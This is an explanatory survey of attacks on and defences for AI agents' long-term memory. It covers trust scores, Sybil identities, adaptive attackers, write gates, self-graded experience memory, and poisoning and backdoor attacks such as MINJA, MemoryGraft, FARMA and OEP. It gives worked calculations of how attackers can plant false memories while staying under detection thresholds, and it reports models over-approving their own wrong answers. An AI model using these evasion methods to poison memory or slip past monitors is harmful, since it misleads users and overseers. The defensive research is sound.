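The score comes from a Beta distribution, a standard way of estimating an unknown probability from counts of successes and failures. Two numbers hold the evidence, α for good acts and β for bad ones, and the score is the good evidence as a share of the total:

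trust = α / (α + β)

Every agent starts with α = 2 and β = 1, which gives a score of 2/3 (0.667). If each act has a weight of 1, three good acts raise the score to 5/6 (0.83), and one bad act then lowers it to 5/7 (0.71). A single act changes the score less as evidence accumulates.

An agent earns trust through writes that are consistent with the rest of memory, verified recalls and a low error rate. It loses trust through contradictory writes, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity. None of these signals proves that a statement is true. An agent can store a false food-safety certificate for a new supplier without contradicting anything in memory, while an honest agent that corrects an outdated delivery time contradicts the existing entry and may lose trust.

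In the simulations, each agent carried out 200 operations. Harmless agents ended with a score of about 0.945, and an agent that wrote false content from the start ended at 0.048. A third kind of agent behaved normally for 100 operations and reached 0.902, then wrote contradictory content for the other 100 and fell to 0.249. No harmless agent lost the right to write.

A final score of 0.249 is low enough for the software to block the agent, but by then the agent could already have stored many false memories. The paper doesn't give the weight of each act, but its scores allow an estimate. If all good acts counted equally, each must have added about 0.07 to α to bring the score to 0.902. Each bad act must then have added about 0.27 to β. With these weights, the score drops below 0.3 at the 77th bad act, so the agent could store about 77 false memories before the software blocked it.

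The paper gives another formula, in which agents start with a trust of 1 and each new signal counts for less than the one before. After 100 signals, the next one has half the effect of the first. This protects a long good record even more.

The owner could at least remove the false memories afterwards, because each memory includes the name of the agent that wrote it. It also includes the agent's trust score at the time of writing, but for the first of the 77 false memories that score would be 0.90. The search function doesn't use the scores to rank its results.

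### How long a good record protects an attacker

The same formula shows how much bad behaviour a good record can cover. After n good acts with a weight of 1, α is n + 2 and β is still 1. After m bad acts with a weight of w, β is 1 + wm. The score falls below 0.5 when β is larger than α:

1 + wm > n + 2, so m > (n + 1) / w

With 100 good acts and w = 1, the agent needs more than 101 bad acts to fall below 0.5, and more than (7n + 11) / 3w = 237 to fall below the blocking threshold of 0.3.

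An attacker can easily build a record of good acts by supplying correct but useless facts, such as shops' opening hours, because the formula gives them the same weight as important ones.

Heavier penalties shorten the attack but also affect honest agents, because everyone makes mistakes and the system will misjudge some correct writes. If a share e of an honest agent's acts count as bad, its score settles at

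(1 − e) / (1 − e + we)

The table shows both effects. The second and third columns give the number of bad acts needed after 100 good ones, and the last column gives the long-run score of an honest agent with 5% of its acts counted as bad.

| Weight of a bad act | Bad acts to fall below 0.5 | Bad acts to fall below 0.3 | Honest agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 238 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 21 | 48 | 0.79 |
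| 10 | 11 | 24 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 3 | 5 | 0.28 |

With a weight of 50, the system would catch the attacker after five false memories, but it would also block an agent that is right 95% of the time. Even with a weight of 10, that agent would score slightly lower than a newcomer with no record.

An attacker who knows the weights can also avoid being caught. With a weight of 10, an agent can do ten good acts for every bad one and its score never falls below 0.5. Nobody could distinguish it by score alone from an honest agent that makes one mistake in every eleven acts.

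Another remedy is to reduce the weight of evidence as it ages. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. Cairn also uses a Beta distribution, but starts with α and β both at 1, and the evidence it has collected loses half its weight every three days.

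Suppose a source gets one good rating a day. Because old ratings fade, the good evidence never adds up to more than about 4.8. If the ratings then turn bad, half of the good evidence is gone after three days and an equal amount of bad evidence has replaced it. The score is back at 0.5, and the next bad rating lowers it further. A year of good behaviour therefore protects the source for no longer than a few weeks of it would.

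Fading limits how long an attack can last but not how much the attacker can do in that time. A source with 100 ratings a day would also take three days to fall to 0.5, enough time for 300 bad acts. An attacker who earns a good record in the morning and uses it that afternoon loses almost none of it to fading.

Letting old evidence fade also lowers trust in honest sources that are rarely consulted. The purchasing assistant may check a certification body's register only once or twice a year. By the next check, the good evidence from the last one has faded, and the register scores the same as a source the assistant has never used.

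### What a new identity is worth

A newcomer to SuperLocalMemory starts with a trust score of 0.667, well above the 0.3 needed to write, so it can store memories immediately. If each bad act has a weight of 1, the score is still 0.33 after three bad acts and drops to 0.29 after the fourth, so each new identity can store four false memories. Sixty new identities can store 240 without any good acts, about as many as one agent could store after 100 good acts.

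With a weight of 10, a newcomer's first bad act lowers its trust score to 0.15. An attacker can then use each identity to plant only one false memory, though one well-chosen falsehood may be enough. An agent with a bad record can also raise its score by taking a new name, since any new name starts at 0.667.

A lower starting score would help against this. But if newcomers started below 0.3, honest ones couldn't write either, so they couldn't earn trust that way. A system could archive a newcomer's claims until the newcomer has a record, as Zahn and Chana's gate does with low-scoring claims, but someone would still have to check whether those claims were right.

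Cairn distinguishes a source that nobody has rated from one that is average. Both may have a score of 0.5, but the unrated one has a confidence of 0. Confidence is n / (n + 3), where n is the amount of evidence, and Cairn does not recommend sources with a confidence below 0.3. A single rating has little effect on the score. If a source's first rating is the worst possible, its published score falls only from 0.5 to 0.458.

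But two full-weight ratings already give a confidence of 0.4, so an attacker with two extra identities could get a new source past this limit. Security researchers call one party's use of many identities a Sybil attack, and Chard and colleagues describe it as a fundamental threat that remains.

Sixty identities are easy to create on an open website and harder to create on a private computer, where the owner connects each agent. But an outsider may not need an identity in SuperLocalMemory, because the system scores the agent that wrote the memory, not the page where the agent found the claim. If the purchasing assistant has a score of 0.945 and stores the supplier's false claim, that score applies to the claim.

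### Behaving well until the scores are fixed

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who earns trust first and abuses it later. The study is about groups of agents that discuss a question, not about memory stores, but trust scores work similarly in both.

The agents answered multiple-choice questions and revised their answers over ten rounds of discussion. One agent, the attacker, defended a wrong answer and tried to persuade the others. Abedini and colleagues counted how often agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, using only questions that the group got right when no attacker was present.

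In the trust system, the agents first answered ten warm-up questions whose answers the system's owner knew. Each agent's trust was the square of its accuracy, so 80% correct gave a trust of 0.64. The owner then froze the scores and showed them next to each agent's messages, with an instruction to follow the most trusted agents rather than the majority. When the attacker also answered the warm-up questions wrongly, this reduced its success rate to between 0.02 and 0.21 across all five models.

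The adaptive attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and then started lying. The table compares its success with that of an attacker in a group without trust scores. In the last column, the owner kept updating the scores after the warm-up, on a random fifth of the questions.

| Model | No trust scores | Frozen scores | Updated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
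| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

For every model, the attacker did better with frozen trust scores than with no trust system. This is probably because agents were instructed to follow trusted agents, which meant the honest majority was supposed to defer to the attacker.

Continuing to update the trust scores undid most of the damage. With three of the five models, however, the attacker still did better than without trust scores. On average over all five, the updated scores gave no protection against this attacker (0.22 with or without them), though they still help against less careful ones. The test was severe because the attacker knew which questions were the warm-up.

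SuperLocalMemory updates its scores continuously, so it is closer to the last column than to the frozen scores. But in Abedini and colleagues' setup, the owner knew the right answer to every question used for an update. A memory system seldom has the right answers and must rely on indirect signs such as contradictions.

### Dishonest ratings

Cairn gets its evidence from other agents, which can lie about their experience. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that give wrong answers, agents that rate everyone else at 0, groups that praise each other and disparage outsiders, and agents that answer correctly at first and later turn malicious. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

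When the raters were honest, Cairn's scores were accurate. For agents that were right only part of the time, the final score differed from their true accuracy by 0.017 on average. Cairn also detected 95% of the agents that turned bad. After Cairn flagged an agent, other agents mostly stopped using it, and its bad ratings faded. It then came back into use until new bad ratings led Cairn to flag it again. An attacker who can wait may therefore be able to attack several times.

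Dishonest raters did little harm while they were a minority, but as their number approached that of the honest raters, Cairn began to classify nearly all honest agents as bad. Detection of the groups that praised each other also collapsed once they were no longer outnumbered. The safety of counting raters depends on limiting how many identities one party can have, so the Sybil problem is more serious here than for a single writer.

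The results also depended on how agents used the scores. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified the liars perfectly, with an F1 of 1.00. When they favoured partners with high scores, F1 was 0.94. When they refused to deal with any agent below a fixed score and confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because nobody dealt with the suspicious agents any more, so no new evidence about them came in. SuperLocalMemory's block at 0.3 could have a similar effect, since an agent blocked from writing can't earn trust through good writes.

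The person or program that produces a rating is another weak point. For agents that run in Claude Code, a small language model can rate each tool automatically after reading an excerpt of its output. The tool's owner wrote that output and may try to use it to influence the rating. Cairn's instructions tell the model to give the lowest score to any output that contains such an attempt, which helps only if the model detects it.

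Popularity is a poor substitute for such ratings. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate about 15,000 comments by 5,000 AI agents on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. An agent's average rating barely correlated with the votes it got from other users (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A second model mostly agreed with the ratings, but they are a model's opinion of the comments' quality and don't show whether the comments were true.

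### Why copies add nothing

If a source's reputation is hard to establish, a memory system can check whether other sources make the same claim. Agreement is weak evidence unless the sources are independent, because they may all have copied the same press release.

Suppose the purchasing assistant gives the supplier's certificate a 10% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A trade directory is nine times as likely to list a real certificate as a fake one, so a listing multiplies the odds by nine, to 1 to 1, or 50%. If two more directories list the certificate after each checking it themselves, they multiply the odds by nine twice more, to 81 to 1, or about 99%.

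If the other two copied the first directory, they would contain the listing whether or not the certificate exists, so they multiply the odds by one and the probability stays at 50%. The assistant sees three directories in both cases, so it can't tell from the number of sources which probability is right. An attacker who owns ten websites can therefore make one claim look like agreement between ten sources.

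In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) measured this problem in lessons that agents draw from their own work. Several agents may report the same lesson because they read the same outdated note or used the same faulty tool. Their system, GovMem, groups reports that share a source, a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, and counts each group as one piece of evidence. It also looks for evidence against the lesson and checks where the lesson applies. It then stores the lesson, rejects it or sends it to a person.

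In a synthetic test, 59.7% of the memories were wrong when a system stored every lesson that agents had repeated often enough. When it counted different sources instead, 62.5% were wrong and it lost half of the valid lessons. With GovMem, 4.0% were wrong, and it kept 96% of the valid lessons while sending 15.1% of candidates to a person. Qi and colleagues built the test around the kinds of dependency that GovMem looks for, so these results are close to the best it could do.

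On 120 candidate lessons from real work, 3.2% of what GovMem stored was wrong, but it stored only 44.8% of the valid lessons by itself and sent 69.2% of all candidates to a person. A simpler rule, which sent every candidate without independent support to a person, had nearly the same error rate (3.3%) but stored 88.1% of the valid lessons and needed less human work.

The hardest test used lessons from other programming agents. Human reviewers examined 133 of them, chosen because they were important or doubtful, and found none that was safe to store automatically. Eleven had passed a check for signs of verification, but in most of these the supposed verification was standard output from testing software or the agent's own commentary. A system therefore has to recognise what counts as evidence, as well as which evidence is dependent.

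### Independent support as a condition for belief

SAGE-Mem, the system in *Before It Persists*, stores observations as evidence. Its write gate turns one into a belief only if the observation has enough independent support and nothing conflicts with it. For the purchasing assistant, the supplier's own page would be evidence of a certificate, and an entry in the certification body's register could turn that evidence into a belief.

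In tests on LoCoMo conversations with added attacks, a strict setting of SAGE-Mem kept all observed attacks out of memory. But the agent completed only 46.0% of its ordinary tasks while under attack, compared with 64.2% with a defence that filtered at retrieval. A related gate for web browsing blocked all 388 attempts to overwrite an answer and hardly reduced the agent's performance, though that agent succeeded at only about 16% of its tasks even without an attack.

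In a wider test that included false text in images and captions, the share of attacks that reached memory fell from 25.5% to 3.7%. The success rate at retrieval fell much less, from 56.4% to 36.9%, perhaps because the few planted items that reached memory were retrieved often.

The loss of ordinary tasks is to be expected, because many true facts, such as a colleague's new email address, have only one source.

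### Agreement among retrieved memories

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for agreement when the agent reads its memory. Planted memories often look harmless on their own. For example, a rule to give priority to urgent-looking emails does harm only when a phishing email arrives. A check made when the rule is saved could easily miss the danger.

For each question, A-MemGuard retrieves several memories and has the language model reason from each one separately. It reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of the main subjects and how they relate, and measures how far each chain differs from the others. If a chain differs by more than a set threshold, A-MemGuard leaves out the memory that produced it and saves the faulty reasoning as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, A-MemGuard compares the agent's plan with these lessons, and if one is similar, the agent has to revise the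 plan.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 95%, and by more than 60% for attacks in which the agent stored its own mistakes and then relied on them. They assume that nearly all memories are harmless, which may well be true of the whole store, but A-MemGuard compares only the few memories it retrieves for one question. If an attacker plants five similar memories about food containers in a store of ten thousand, those five can be the majority of the memories retrieved for a question on that topic, and A-MemGuard may then discard the true memory.

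*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this weakness. An attacker with direct write access to memory defeated A-MemGuard's check by planting entries that supported one another.

Comparing memories can also make an honest correction look wrong. If four memories give a supplier's delivery time as five days and the newest gives it as two, the newest is the outlier even if it is right. With only one memory on a subject, there is nothing to compare, and *MemForm* (2026) had to skip the check in such cases when it tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard. Like Zahn and Chana's read-time critic, the check takes more computation with each additional memory retrieved, as *MEMSAD* (2026) points out.

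In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das treat some kinds of agreement as a warning. Their system also works at retrieval, but it first looks at the records attached to the memories instead of their text. It checks whether the memories came from the same writers, whether they arrived in a short burst, and whether they came from the same context. It flags clear cases immediately and passes doubtful ones to a language model.

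Deshmukh and Das tested 12 attacks on 48 combinations of language models, search methods and datasets. A language model that judged each memory separately had a median recall (the share of attacks caught) of 30%, and MemShield raised this to 100%. MemShield also made 67.8% fewer calls to the judging model. Its expected rate of false alarms is at most about 8.2%, as long as later memories resemble the harmless ones they used to set the threshold. A firm that imports a supplier catalogue in one afternoon may break that condition, because honest records would also arrive in a burst from one writer.

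An attacker who knows about MemShield could use different accounts and spread the entries over several weeks. This would take more time and resources, but the origin of the content would then be the only remaining evidence that the entries belong together. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested a defence that tracks where content came from. The defence resisted faked agreement between sources, but attacks still succeeded 47% of the time when the agent summarised or repeated the planted content, because the new text no longer carried a record of its origin.

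## Memory that stores what appears to have worked

An agent can use reputation and agreement to decide which sources to believe, but sometimes it can act and see what happens instead. After it attempts a task and receives a verdict on whether it succeeded, it stores the attempt, or a lesson from it, in its experience memory. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves what it stored and uses it as a guide.

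Suppose the purchasing assistant's order fails because the supplier's form rejects orders without a tax number. The assistant can save a note to enter the tax number first, and it can learn this without knowing whether the supplier is honest. But a false order confirmation would lead it to save a method that doesn't work.

The idea became popular in 2023. Reflexion kept an agent's written reflections on its failed attempts, and ExpeL drew lessons from successes as well as failures (Nakayashiki, *Lessons from Luck*, 2026).

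### How ReasoningBank turns attempts into lessons

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system in which a language model judges whether each attempt succeeded. When a new task arrives, the agent searches its memory for similar past tasks and adds the notes from them to its instructions. After the attempt, the language model reads the task and the record of the agent's actions, then labels the attempt a success or a failure without a correct answer to compare it with.

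The label determines what kind of lesson the system stores. After a success, the system prompts a model for strategies that worked, and after a failure, for mistakes to avoid. It then adds any resulting notes to memory, so both successes and failures can produce lessons. If the judge mistakes a failure for a success, the system will store the failed method as a strategy to use again.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on simulated websites (the WebArena benchmark) and on faults in real software (SWE-Bench-Verified). The table shows the share of tasks completed.

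| Tasks and model | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Websites, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Websites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Software, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| Software, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

Lessons from failures contributed to the gain. The agent completed 39.0% of the shopping tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both. But recording a failure helps only if the system treats it as a failure. The completion rate of Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier system that stores successful routines, fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers added failures to its memory.

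On the same shopping tasks, the judge's verdict was right 72.7% of the time. To test how much its mistakes mattered, Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Perfect labels gave the best results, but the agent did about equally well at any accuracy between 70% and 90%. They conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to errors in the verdict. The test covers only random errors, which are as likely to affect good methods as bad ones.

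### Storing everything or only what worked

ReasoningBank labels every attempt, while a simpler design stores only the attempts that appear successful. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of this simpler design in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They used one agent that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on internet-connected devices. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks under one of four rules for adding more examples.

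| Rule for adding an attempt | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Add everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Add what agrees with the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new in all three cases, though barely so for network attacks. The strictest rule did best in all three. On hospital records, it was three times as accurate as storing everything and kept fewer than half as many entries. Using the language model's verdicts also beat storing everything, but for driving it did worse than adding nothing. The strict rule stands in for a careful human reviewer, and most working agents have neither a reviewer nor access to the correct answer.

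Xiong and colleagues trace these results to what they call experience-following. The more closely a stored task resembles the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. The agent therefore copies both correct methods and mistakes from stored examples. If it stores an attempt that repeats a mistake, that attempt becomes an example for later tasks.

To measure this spread in the driving agent, they let it retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. With the two looser rules, the performance gap between the uncorrected and corrected memory widened as the agent completed more tasks. With the strict rule, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the uncorrected memory did slightly better. In another test, they added errors to the initial examples, and performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks even though the agent stored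 nothing new.

An agent can also use later outcomes to decide which records to delete. Xiong and colleagues deleted a record if the tasks that had retrieved it went badly on average. With correct verdicts on those tasks, deletion raised accuracy on hospital records from 38.89% to 42.65% and on network attacks from 63.33% to 67.67%. With the language model's verdicts, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.67% to 53.08%, and they observe that the judge sometimes removed useful examples. An attacker who controls the verdicts could presumably use the same rule to delete good memories.

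### Random errors and forged verdicts

Suppose the purchasing assistant places 100 orders, half with a poor method that succeeds 30% of the time and half with a good one that succeeds 70% of the time. The poor method produces 15 successes and the good one 35. If the assistant stores only successes, 30% of the examples in its memory come from the poor method, compared with 50% if it stores every order. Even if every order is correctly judged a success or failure, some examples of the poor method remain in memory because that method sometimes works.

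If 20% of the verdicts are randomly flipped, the assistant loses 3 of the poor method's 15 real successes and accepts 7 of its 35 failures, which makes 19 records. The good method has 28 real successes left and gains 3 failures, which makes 31. The poor method now accounts for 38% of memory. In general, if a share f of verdicts is flipped at random, its share of memory is:

0.3 + 0.4f

This reaches 50% only when half the verdicts are wrong. Below that error rate, random errors make the gate less useful, but it still does better than storing everything.

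An attacker can make every poor attempt look successful, for example by faking the order confirmations. All 50 poor attempts then enter memory beside the 35 good ones, so the poor method's share is 59% and the assistant would have been better off without a gate. The attacker can remove the gate's whole benefit by forging verdicts on just 20 of the 35 failures, as many as in the random case, because memory then holds 35 poor records and 35 good ones.

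Experience-following widens the difference. Suppose the assistant chooses each method in proportion to how often it appears in memory, then after every 100 orders replaces its memory with the apparent successes from that round. The table shows the poor method's share after each round.

| Verdicts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| 20% flipped at random | 38% | 27% | 19% |
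| Poor attempts always look successful | 59% | 67% | 74% |

If the errors are random, the assistant still learns the good method, but more slowly. This may help explain why ReasoningBank coped with an unreliable judge, although ReasoningBank also stores lessons from failures and copies methods less mechanically. If the verdicts are forged, the assistant learns the poor method and gets worse with more experience.

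### When the model grades its own work

A language model judging answers tends to approve the kind it would give itself, so its mistakes are not random, even though nobody directs them. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions, grade their own answers and store both. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The researchers did not check answers the same way for every model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

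When the memory ranked records by their grades, the agent reused the most overrated wrong answers more often. Ignoring the grade when searching doesn't remove the problem if the agent still sees it, because the agent gives more weight to a record marked as correct. Asadolahi and colleagues describe the result with two equations:

e = e₀ + κp

next p = eℓ / [eℓ + (1 − e)s]

- p is the share of trusted memories that are wrong.
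- e is the agent's error rate, and e₀ is its error rate when none of those memories are wrong.
- κ measures how much wrong memories increase the error rate.
- ℓ is the share of wrong answers that the model approves, and s is the share of right answers it approves.

They measured these values on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. The agent's basic error rate was 32%, and it approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones. Out of 100 queries, it would approve about 24 wrong ones and 61 right ones, so 28% of its trusted memories would be wrong. But the wrong memories cause further errors. With κ at 0.38, the next two rounds raise the share to 39% and 43%, and it levels off at 45%. In the actual memory, 42% of trusted records were wrong, which is much closer to the model's prediction with feedback than to the 28% expected without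 it.

Using a stronger model as the judge helped little. Asadolahi and colleagues had several judges re-grade Claude Haiku's factual answers and measured how closely the new grades correlated with the truth (1 is a perfect correlation). The original grades had a correlation of 0.22. Re-grading by GPT-5.4 raised this to 0.32, while the smallest GPT-5.4 model lowered it to 0.06. A judge that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. Combining three GPT judges also helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes.

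An agent that looks up evidence must again decide which sources to trust, since an attacker may have written them. Asadolahi and colleagues found checks for database queries that take less work and use no outside text. Their method, LUCID, lowers a query's stored grade if the query crashes, returns nothing where the question expects an answer, or searches for a name that doesn't appear in the question. It misses many wrong queries, but about 90% of those it flags are wrong.

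Self-graded memory raised the agent's accuracy on the BIRD questions from 52.4% without memory to 54.0%, while LUCID raised it to 56.9%. These figures are averages of two runs, in which LUCID beat self-grading by 1.9 and 3.9 points.

### Lessons drawn from luck

A correct verdict can also mislead, because chance can make a sound decision fail or a bad one succeed. Nakayashiki tested whether agents draw lessons from such chance outcomes and whether those lessons affect their next decision.

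Nakayashiki invented 256 recurring office tasks, such as sending invoices or exporting data, each with two tools that cost the same. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. He also scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the two tools, and assigned that run either a success or a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson about the run, using ReasoningBank's published instructions with small changes.

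A new session of the same model then had to choose a tool for the next run. It received the log, the result of the previous run, and one memory item, which was either the lesson or an irrelevant fact. The better tool still had the better record in the log, regardless of the previous result, and the lesson added no observations to those in the log. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers.

Lessons from chance failures had a clear effect on which tool the models chose. After the better tool had failed, models that read the lesson about that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when they read either an irrelevant fact or a lesson written after a success. Lessons from chance successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded, the models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% without it. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed some effect, choosing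 the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none without it.

The difference may arise because ReasoningBank instructs the model, after a failure, to explain why the attempt failed and how to prevent it. This instruction implies that the agent made a mistake, even when it was only unlucky. After a lucky success, the log contains a warning against the worse tool. Nakayashiki also points out that his scripts gave a reason for the good decision but not for the bad one, which may have contributed to the difference.

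He tried two changes to the instructions. The first added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. The second used the same instruction after both successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

| Model | Original instructions | Added note | Single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
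|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

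The average fell from 11.6% to 7.5% with the note and to 3.1% with the single instruction, but neither change helped Mistral Large 4 much. Either change might also stop an agent from learning that a tool has really broken. Nakayashiki didn't test this, since every failure in his study was temporary.

Not every choice of the worse tool was a clear mistake. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so a recent failure carried no information about the next run. The lesson's effect in those tasks was 4.2 percentage points, compared with 18.1 points in the half without this statement. Without it, an agent that avoids a tool because it has just failed may be reasonably cautious.

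In three printed examples that led to the worse tool, the lesson advised switching to the other tool if the first one failed during a run. The model applied this advice to the first choice of the next run. The advice may be sensible in its original setting, so the fault may lie in how the model used it. The same lesson had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded. The study doesn't separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of reading about the failure twice.

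These results come from invented tasks that involved one lesson and one choice at a time. Nakayashiki relied on language models for most of the design, analysis and drafting, and no outside human reviewer has assessed the study. But he published the full plan before the main run and the complete records afterwards, so others can check the analysis.

The study also included a planted memory that ordered the agent to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed it four times, but both often followed lessons they had written themselves. Resistance to planted commands is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist misleading lessons. The agent might write a harmful lesson itself if a rival service could make the better tool fail once or fake its error message, so an attacker might not need to write anything into memory.

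### True experiences that teach a false rule

In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked agents with correct experiences. The attacker submits problems in which an unusual method works, together with warnings of serious harm if the agent doesn't use it. When the agent later reviews its history, it may turn the unusual method into a general rule and apply it to ordinary problems, where the method fails.

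The attacker needs only an ordinary user's access and never edits the memory directly. But the attack works only if the agent turns conversations into general rules and uses them in later, separate sessions. If each user had a separate memory, attackers would mostly harm themselves. The table shows accuracy on ordinary tasks before and after the attack.

| Agent and subject | No memory | Memory before attack | Memory after attack |
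|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 82.57% | 91.43% | 40.29% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 84.29% | 87.14% | 42.86% |
| GPT-4o, use of tools | 93.86% | 98.25% | 86.84% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, mathematics | 96.00% | 98.86% | 28.57% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, medicine | 91.71% | 93.14% | 69.43% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, use of tools | 98.25% | 100.0% | 96.49% |

In every row, agents did worse with the attacked memory than with no memory. Accuracy held up best with tools, but the agents took more steps. The GPT-4o agent took 2.87 steps per task instead of 1.18, and the extra steps cost its owner money even when the answer is right.

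Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more vulnerable. The mathematics results fit this, but in medicine GPT-5.4 lost fewer points than GPT-4o (about 24 compared with about 44). The two agents also used different software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's ability.

A better judge would not stop this attack, because the attacker's solutions are correct and should be accepted. Only the claim about where the method applies is false. To prevent the attack, the judge would have to test the general rule on other problems, or the agent would have to store the conditions under which the method works. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes SkillPoison, another attack that exploits this weakness. It removes those conditions from successful experiences, so the agent learns a skill that does harm in other situations.

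The same paper presents an attack on a security system that learns from the attacks it detects. The attacker sends a real attack, and the system identifies it correctly but learns too broad a rule from it. The system then continues to block that attack but also refuses legitimate requests. As with the strict write gates in earlier examples, the damage is useful work that the agent no longer does.

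### Forged successes and forged decisions

Other attackers cause false verdicts by supplying the answers used to judge an agent's attempts. Some agents learn reusable skills from practice tasks, checking their attempts against reference answers. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), the attacker writes a limited number of tasks and their reference answers, then adds them to the practice set. An attempt at one of these tasks counts as successful if it matches what the attacker wants.

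This attacker needs a way to contribute practice tasks, a copy of the existing ones and knowledge of how the agent learns, but not access to the model or its finished skills. To set off the harmful behaviour, the attacker must also attach a trigger to a later task. The paper argues that these conditions are realistic because many such systems are open source and may take practice tasks from public collections or users.

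MINJA requires less of the attacker, who only needs to be able to send queries, as any user can. Karamchandani and colleagues describe it as an attack in which specially written queries lead the agent to store harmful examples in its own memory. The examples can affect other users only if the agent also draws on them when serving those users.

A 2026 re-evaluation found that the original tests of MINJA used idealised conditions. The MemoryDojo results showed that ordinary memories can crowd out planted ones, so an experience memory with few genuine examples on a subject is probably easier to influence.

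In MemoryGraft, the attacker plants records of seemingly successful past work in the agent's memory. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent can learn unsafe habits from these records, such as skipping checks. The attacker needs a way to place the records but doesn't need to fake a task's result while the agent is working on it. A gate that judges attempts as they finish won't stop records that enter memory by another route.

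Karamchandani and colleagues forge records of an agent's decisions. Their attack, FARMA, plants entries that look like the agent's own notes and falsely record a safety check as complete. In one test setting, an agent normally validates patient data before importing it into a hospital database. If it retrieves a note that an earlier system has validated this kind of data, it may import the data without checking. A fact-checker would find no medical error in the note, because the false statement is about the agent's own work.

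The attacker must be able to write to the agent's memory, which is much more access than MINJA requires. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that a compromised add-on, a memory shared between users or an employee with access to the database could provide this access. The attacker must also know the format of the agent's notes, but doesn't need to read its existing memory or watch it work. The forged entries list the agent as their author and are labelled as verified, but the label offers no protection when anyone who can write an entry can also choose its label.

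In tests with three kinds of agent and three models, FARMA succeeded in up to 100% of trials against agents without defences. A filter that examined the wording and structure of new entries reduced the success rate to as low as 0%, with no false alarms on 326 harmless records. The researchers did not test the filter against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked.

An agent could defeat FARMA by repeating every safety check, regardless of what its memory contains. Karamchandani and colleagues object that this would lose the time memory is supposed to save. The agent would lose less time if it repeated only the checks that protect against serious or irreversible harm, such as validating patient data, and relied on its notes for the rest.

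## Reliability read from wording, and a limit set by origin

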